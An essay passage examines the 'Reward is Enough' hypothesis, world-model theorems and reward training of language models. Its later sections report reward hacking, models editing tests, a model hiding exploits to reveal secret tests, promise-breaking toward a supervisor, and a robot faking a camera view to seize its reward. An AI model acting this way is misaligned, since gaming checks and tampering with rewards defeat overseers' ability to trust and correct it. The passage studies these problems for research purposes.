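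Silver and colleagues think that even general intelligence needs no definition beyond maximising reward. Legg and Hutter average an agent's performance over a vast range of environments, but Silver and colleagues think one environment is enough if it is as varied as ours, because an agent would already have to pursue a vast range of subgoals over a long life in it.

### Having abilities and learning them

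The first two steps apply to any agent that maximises reward, whether evolution, a programmer or luck produced it. The third is about how to build such an agent, and Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning would fail in some conceivable environments.

"Reward Is Enough" gives a good reason why most agents would have to learn. An agent's memory is limited, and it can't know in advance what its life will be like. Suppose there are 1,000 possible habitats, surviving in each takes 1 megabyte of knowledge, and a brain holds 10 megabytes. An animal can't be born knowing how to survive in all of them, but it can learn to survive in the one it is born into. Some knowledge still has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle can't learn to run from lions by trial and error.

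"Reward is enough" also argues that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its reward, it must eventually produce any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. This seems too strong. Suppose a squirrel's first fake stores are clumsy and fool nobody, so making them only lowers its return from 60 nuts to 55. A squirrel that keeps only changes that immediately raise its return will give up on deception, although skilled deception would bring the return to 85. The environment demands deception, in the sense that maximising return requires it, but the squirrel doesn't learn it.

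AlphaZero supports both the claim that abilities serve reward and the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce them, but only for board games. The example of a squirrel supports at most the first claim, since evolution supplied much of what a squirrel can do.

### Whether the hypothesis is empty

Any behaviour maximises some reward, such as the one described in an earlier section, which gives 1 for the desired action in each state and 0 otherwise. If "reward" can mean anything, saying that intelligence maximises it explains nothing. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complains that *Reward is enough* offers no specific evidence and repeatedly points out that the solutions we observe are consistent with the hypothesis.

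Silver and colleagues anticipated the first part of this objection. They agree that a designer can encode any behaviour in a tailor-made reward, but say they are making a much stronger claim, that many simple rewards, none of them designed to produce intelligence, would lead to similar abilities. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To maximise this reward, the agent might have to learn about tides, use tools and vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology or even found a pebble-collecting company.

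This means the hypothesis could be tested, at least in principle, by putting agents with different simple rewards in the same rich environment and seeing whether they develop the same abilities. AlphaZero isn't quite such a test, because its reward (winning) stayed the same while the game changed. Its results show that one reward can produce different abilities in different environments.

Some rewards clearly demand very little. If a reward of 1 comes for every step that an agent stands still, and nothing threatens it, the best policy needs no perception or planning at all. The hypothesis therefore has to be about most of the rewards we would think of giving, which is vaguer than one would like but isn't empty. (Whether the reward should be a single number at all is a separate dispute, which Vamplew and colleagues began and an earlier section covered.)

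### How much the environment contributes

Someone might accept the pebble story but attribute the agent's intelligence entirely to the environment. In an empty room with a pebble dispenser, the same reward would produce an agent that presses a button.

Silver and colleagues accept that the environment shapes what an agent becomes, but argue that intelligence of some kind will emerge in any sufficiently rich environment, just as human brains develop sophisticated abilities in every culture. They ask which objective could produce all forms of intelligence, and leave aside which environment would produce the most.

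"Reward is Enough" argues that reward is enough given a rich environment and an agent capable of learning from it. Assuming these conditions is fair, but it makes the title misleading. Lecture slides from McGill University, based on the paper by Silver and colleagues, suggest a more accurate slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough". The rich environment may well be the hardest part of building such an agent. DeepMind could simulate Go perfectly because its rules fit on a page, but nobody has a simulator that includes people whom an agent could persuade to help it.

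### Learning from scratch

Even in a rich environment, an agent that starts with no knowledge may almost never find a reward. Suppose it has to make 20 choices between two options, and gets a reward only if all 20 are right. Choosing at random, it needs about a million attempts on average to get the reward (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If each right choice brought its own reward, the agent would need at most two tries per choice, or 40 in total.

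AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, yet it learned, partly because it played against itself. A beginner who plays only against champions loses every game and learns little from the results. In self-play, the opponent is always equally good, so every game that isn't drawn has a winner whose moves are worth imitating. Few tasks outside games provide an equally matched opponent.

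AlphaZero also needed a huge number of games. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, according to DeepMind's 2018 account. That is about 200 times as many as someone would play at ten games a day for 60 years. A robot practising a one-minute task in a real kitchen would need about 84 years to make 44 million attempts.

Silver and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't have to learn from the reward alone. It can learn to predict future reward, which gives it feedback long before the reward arrives. It can also learn to predict its observations and plan with those predictions, or watch what other agents do. These methods all help the agent maximise reward, so they are compatible with the hypothesis. But they weaken the practical advice one might take from their paper's title. If agents learn mostly from predicting and watching, and only occasionally from reward, a researcher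 should probably spend most of their effort on prediction.

### Why competent agents must contain a model of their world

The first step of the argument relies on intuition about what an environment requires. The squirrel "must presumably" have each ability on the list, though there is now a proof in one case.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether an agent needs to know how its environment works to achieve many goals in it. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and an agent can react to what it perceives. Many successful agents have no component that predicts what will happen next, which seems to support Brooks.

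The set-up is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in sequence.

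The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent has to achieve it at least 0.75 × 80% = 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate is off by at most

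√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5, the largest possible error is:

| Depth of goals, n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

If an agent does only 1% as well as the best possible agent, but does so even for goals with 10,001 subgoals, the bound requires it to contain a model as accurate as the one required of a perfect agent for goals with 101 subgoals.

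The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require pulling the lever 100 times, but in one the door must open at most k times, and in the other it must open more than k times. The agent has to signal its choice with its first action. If k is 20, a competent agent chooses "more than 20", and if k is 40, it chooses "at most 40". It switches at k = 30, so we can infer from its choices that the door opens about 30% of the time, even if the agent never represented this number explicitly.

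Rare events are an exception. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error can be as large as 0.014, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may not know that the event can happen. Agents that only have to get the next step right are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. Even so, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents learned to achieve. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see,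 and proves that a model can also be recovered from less general agents.

This is good support for the idea that competence requires knowledge, but it covers only part of what Silver and colleagues need. The theorem is about agents that can achieve many goals, whereas they start from one reward, and an agent can maximise one reward with much less knowledge. In the earlier example with two rooms, suppose that moving from A to B works only some of the time, and that a failed attempt earns nothing. At γ = 0.9, trying to move is the best policy whenever it works more than one time in nine. The best policy is therefore the same whether moving works 12% of the time or every time, and an agent can follow it without knowing which is true.

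Silver and colleagues can reply that in a rich enough world, one reward creates many subgoals, and the theorem would then apply to those. But this again relies on the intuition about rich environments, which the theorem doesn't prove. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that learning from reward would produce such an agent in a reasonable time. Richens and colleagues think their result shows how hard it is to train a general agent, since it has to be at least as difficult as learning an accurate model of the agent's world.

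### Language models and reward

Developers build today's most capable general systems by first training a language model to predict human text, and only then training it on rewards.

In 2021, Silver and colleagues doubted that prediction could be enough to produce intelligence. They argued that prediction gives an agent no principle for choosing actions, and that imitation confines it mostly to what people already do. For example, even many recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. They thought that language modelling in particular might not produce abilities such as using language to achieve something in a changing situation.

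The success of language models does not refute the hypothesis that reward is enough, because the hypothesis does not claim that reward is necessary. However, these models acquired much of their knowledge and language before they received any reward, so they are poor evidence that reward alone would have produced either. A defender of the hypothesis could count each correctly predicted word as a reward, but then almost any training method would be an example of reward maximisation, and Roitblat's complaint would be justified.

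A better reply is that the hypothesis allows an agent to learn from human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list teachers, tools and libraries among the things an agent might find in its environment. A child who learns to read because reading is useful is still maximising reward. Unlike a language model in its first phase of training, the child chooses what to read and sees what happens when they act on it.

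DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, comes closer to a test. According to DeepSeek's original report, this training raised the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Using the trained model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back to check earlier steps. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so this looks like a small example of abilities developing because they help maximise a simple reward. But Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the base model sometimes reconsidered its steps even before reinforcement learning. The base model had been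 trained on trillions of words of human writing, including some by people correcting their own mistakes. The "Zero" in R1-Zero means that the model was not fine-tuned on worked examples before reinforcement learning, whereas AlphaZero began with only random weights and the rules of the game.

### Whether reward training adds abilities

In the 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues gave base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. A model that has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it at least once in k attempts.

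For example, suppose that training makes a model much better at one problem and slightly worse at another:

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but fewer when given many. The trained models' solutions were mostly ones that the base models were already fairly likely to produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems they solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

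Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (also 2025) that a base model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. This is a real problem when the model gets many attempts. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, the trained model did better than the base model for every number of attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them, so guessing is probably only part of the explanation.

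In *ProRL*, another 2025 reply, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model on varied problems for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts it was given. This suggests that some of the earlier results reflected short training on narrow sets of problems rather than a limit of reinforcement learning.

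The distinction between adding an ability and bringing one out is less clear than it sounds. A language model gives every text some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any correct solution. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in two, it seems odd to say that the base model could already solve the problem. In the same sense, AlphaZero's random initial network could already play a perfect game of chess, with a tiny probability, but few people would say that training merely brought out its skill at chess.

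In practice, learning from reward depends on the initial probability of a sensible answer. GRPO learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group is wrong. Training on human text makes sensible answers likely enough for the model to then learn from reward. The evidence from language models therefore supports combining human text with reward, and shows how much reward can add. It doesn't show whether an agent could do without human text.

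### Betting on experience

Silver and Sutton think that maximising reward must eventually produce intelligence. In *The Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that further progress needs a source of data that improves as the agent does. An agent soon outgrows any fixed method of generating data, but one that learns from interacting with its environment gets new experience as its actions improve. They expect this kind of data to dwarf the human data that today's systems use. In *The Shape of the Ask*, rustj reports that Silver repeated the argument in an April 2026 Wired interview, describing language models as fundamentally limited by their dependence on human data.

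Their example of the transition is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that was the first program to achieve a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is a good example of experience outgrowing human data, but AlphaProof is also another system that started from human data, so it doesn't show that the first 100,000 proofs were unnecessary. The argument about the limits of human data is strongest against models that only imitate, and language models trained with reward already learn partly from their own attempts.

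Both authors have since founded companies to pursue the idea, and the companies plan to do without different things.

Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company is working on what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They imagine the superlearner rediscovering language, science and mathematics. This plan goes well beyond the 2021 hypothesis, which allowed an agent to learn from teachers and libraries.

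Ineffable has the money to try, having raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Three of its six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II. In June, the company agreed to use Google Cloud's data centres (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

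Sutton left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab wants to build agents that keep learning as they operate, instead of training once on a fixed dataset (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*). Its long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

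*The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's 2025 plan for a reward-maximising agent, has the agent learn a separate step size for each weight in its network. The agent also invents its own subtasks, learns to solve them, learns to predict what its solutions will lead to, and plans with those predictions. It therefore includes a world model by design, which is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

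The two companies seem to disagree about the environment an agent should learn in. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's agent as learning in a world built to teach it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent trained in a simulated world will encounter much that its simulator left out. But a simulator can run millions of attempts in hours, while an agent learning in the real world has to wait for things to happen.

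In the same interview, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure that. An agent that never stops learning would need to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable".

Few results have been published so far. Oak Lab's first research post compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights, with NetworkIDBD, a learning method named after IDBD, Sutton's 1992 algorithm that gives each weight its own step size. The comparison helps show how efficiently a network learns, but it provides little evidence about which abilities a reward will produce. Neither company appears to have presented an agent that acquired broad abilities from reward without human data. Language would be a particularly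 hard test for Ineffable, because an agent with no human text or speech to learn from would have to invent a language and would need other agents to talk to.

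## Whether an agent trained on reward has reward as its goal

Even if training on reward produces a capable agent, that agent doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. The designer's aim, the reward used in training and what the trained agent pursues can all differ.

Randløv and Alstrøm wanted their simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, but it rode in circles because their reward encouraged that. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

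An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

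J(π) doesn't distinguish the two policies during training, because running right and looking for the coin earn the same reward. If the coin is at the right-hand end of only half the levels in a later test, the policy that runs right collects it half as often as the policy that looks for it. The same problem arises in experiments on animals and people, where, as *Goals and the Structure of Experience* points out, an experimenter can't assume that a subject's preferences match the reward the task supplies.

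### The argument that reward only shapes an agent

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent but usually doesn't become the agent's goal. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the narrower point that a model can reliably get high reward without any internal concept of reward.

The argument is mainly about policy gradient methods, which make actions more probable when a high return follows them. The reward is a number used in the update, and the policy need not receive it as an input. If a robot is rewarded whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations in its network that led it to detect the rubbish and pick it up. Training strengthens computations about reward only if the network already performed them and they helped to produce the action.

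The same goes for actions the robot never tries. Suppose that on each run it has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button that delivers its reward. Over a million runs, the chance that it ever presses the button is about 0.1%, so training almost certainly never reinforces pressing it. Q-learning's guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did that would soon destroy itself.

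Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as putting rubbish in bins. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but that isn't most people's main goal. Turner also thinks that an agent that already cared about clean floors would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the agent more inclined to press it again, and the floors would stay dirty.

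Turner allows for exceptions such as AIXI, which chooses its actions by calculating expected reward and so would take control of its reward if it could. Turner has also since acknowledged overlooking language models in the original argument. They can have thoughts about reward before any reinforcement learning because they first learn from human text. This exception covers most of today's capable general systems.

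### Why a capable agent might seek the signal itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the opposing case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an advanced agent that has to work out what its rewards are for. People send it a large reward when something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". It then has a reason to wirehead, meaning to take control of the reward.

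For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at each step if a camera's picture shows a tidy room. Cleaning earns 0.8 per step on average, which is worth 8 at γ = 0.9. The robot could instead hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera. This earns 1 per step if the reward depends on the picture and nothing if it depends on the room. The robot's experience so far fits both possibilities. If it gives the first a probability of p, trying the photograph once and then keeping the better option is worth

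10p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 + 2.8p

which is more than 8 whenever p is above about 29%. At γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 4%. The robot is doing what the Bayes-optimal agent did with the untried option in an earlier section. The reward does in fact depend on the picture, so holding up the photograph also has the higher J. Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward outside the agent's control, but this is a convention for describing a task, and a real robot may be able to get around it.

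In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) use causal diagrams to identify when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward and how a different design could remove that incentive.

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of agent training will produce. Turner pictures a policy made of tendencies that past rewards strengthened. Cohen and colleagues picture an agent that forms theories about where reward comes from and plans accordingly. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx suggests another possibility, that reward is evidence about what is valuable. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without receiving any reward or punishment. If agents learn this way, the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe is that the agents will misread the evidence.

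### Why behaviour does not identify a goal

We can't settle whether an agent has reward as its goal by watching what it does. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a J of 0, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this makes zero reward a possible answer in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward from behaviour. As with the tailor-made rewards in the previous section, we therefore learn nothing about a system from the claim that it maximises some reward.

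An observer can't tell less trivial rewards apart either. In the earlier two-room example, moving from A to B was best as long as the reward for staying in A was below 1.8. Seeing the agent move doesn't reveal whether that reward is 1.7, 0 or −1,000. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward.

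Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that would make a given policy optimal, then looked for one that clearly separates that policy from the alternatives. In the two rooms, moving at once is worth 1.8 more than staying one step first if staying earns 0, 0.1 more if staying earns 1.7, and no more if all rewards are zero. This standard therefore favours the first explanation over the other two. It rules out trivial answers, but an agent whose true reward for staying is 1.7 would behave exactly like one whose reward for staying is 0.

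The observer also has to know how the environment works. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. They prove that if all environments are equally likely, each deterministic policy is the single best one in an equal share of them. With three states and two actions, there are eight such policies, and each is best in one eighth of the environments, whatever the reward. The proof swaps the effects of two actions, which also swaps the policies that use them. So if a robot always presses the left button, an observer who has no idea what the buttons do learns nothing about its goal.

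### Goals as predictions

Sutton borrowed his view of goals from the philosopher Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, so one works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, a player who knows nothing about a chess computer's circuits can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way really does have beliefs and desires.

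*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. This goes further than Dennett did in 1981, when he called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that people can detect only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well it works.

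Dennett applies the strategy even to thermostats. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replies in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a thermostat that "tries" to keep a room near 68 degrees just closes a switch at 66 and opens it at 70. That one mechanism explains everything the goal explains, so the goal adds nothing. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contrasts this with an animal looking for food. The animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single mechanism covers just those cases. The goal therefore adds something to the explanation, because it identifies what the cases have in common.

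Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses the best action for some goal, with occasional mistakes. If both descriptions start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and D is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

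They tested this with a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device reacted only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 0.000012 and D about 0.000000013, which makes the probability of an agent about 99.9%. These are some of the results:

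| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times as probable it made the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The answer depends on the agent. In another run, the triangle headed towards the magenta balloon and then turned back to the green one. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with a fixed goal, but treating it as an agent that can occasionally change its goal explained it far better than either.

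A system can count as an agent even if it only reacts to its inputs. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without looking ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and can be used to predict much of what the network does.

### Measuring goal-directedness

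MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead of a mechanical rule. They model a system that pursues the goal with some level of competence, choose the level that best fits the observed behaviour, and measure how much better this model predicts the behaviour than guessing does. In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal chance and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the mouse's goal-directedness is

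0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

This is a different quantity from J. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour can be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is, although its J is the lowest possible. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. They computed optimal policies in a small grid, rather than training agents, and found that goal-directedness fell as they enlarged the goal from one square to four. Adding goal squares can't lower the highest possible J, but it makes the goal easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

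We can apply the measure to a simplified coin game, in which an agent chooses once between left and right and always goes right:

| Where the coin is | Score for the goal "get the coin" | Score for the goal "reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either side with equal chance | 0 | 0.69 |

The scores differ only if someone moves the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations in which the system is observed, and that a goal may predict behaviour well in one setting but not in another.

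The measure is informative only for goals about something other than the agent's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up, because every deterministic policy gets the highest score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say, scoring a language model on goals about its own text would reveal little. The measure also compares a goal's predictions only with guessing, so a reliable thermostat scores highly, which leaves Bennett's objection unanswered.

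### Changing what a model believes about its reward

Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by changing the situation. Abel and Ho describe an experiment in which a rat learns to find water in a maze, and then the researcher moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence that it had a goal.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, similarly changed what language models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs change its behaviour.

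Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred Python code in style A and that users preferred style B. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model following either preference. If the first copy then used style A 80% of the time and the second copy used it 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The preferences have to conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

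To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had learned to please, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

They then studied four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to each of the alternatives: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The relative influence of those three changed much less.

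Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
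|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the late checkpoint's beliefs about reward greatly changed its behavior, which counts against the idea that reward leaves behind only habits. But the results fit Turner's account of how training works. If a model already has the concept of a grader and thinking about graders helps it score well, training will reinforce that thinking. At least for this model, Turner originally underestimated how likely such thoughts were to occur before training reinforced them.

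The results only partly support Cohen and colleagues. The test can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Following a grader's preferences is also very different from taking control of the reward. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

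Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is fairly direct evidence that the model was using the idea of a grader to get reward.

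### What else changes when a model exploits its reward

Reward hacking doesn't by itself show that a model seeks reward. A model might learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, just as the agent in the coin game learned to run right. Still, reward hacking is common in current systems. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

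To see whether hacking accompanies something broader, Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems. The training rewarded only passing automatic tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents were about coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned more than how to edit tests. The small change in Kimi K2.5 suggests that the size of the effect varies. Redwood's researchers had also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b internalised its training more.

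Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to hack their rewards became misaligned more generally, including in behaviour unrelated to tests. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable can partly prevent this. The model may do the same thing for the same reward with or without that instruction, yet it learns something different. This favours Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the model was "thinking" when it received the reward.

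Similar changes can happen in models trained without reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that became broadly misaligned after learning to imitate bad code or bad advice. Further training on a small number of correct answers, even on a different subject, suppressed the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used 240 prompts to test models fine-tuned on insecure code. It found that they mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the problem. Because these models learned from examples, their misbehaviour can't come from having learned to seek reward. If a model that has hacked its reward starts to misbehave elsewhere, that is therefore weak evidence that reward has become its goal. Tests that change the model's beliefs about the reward are more informative.
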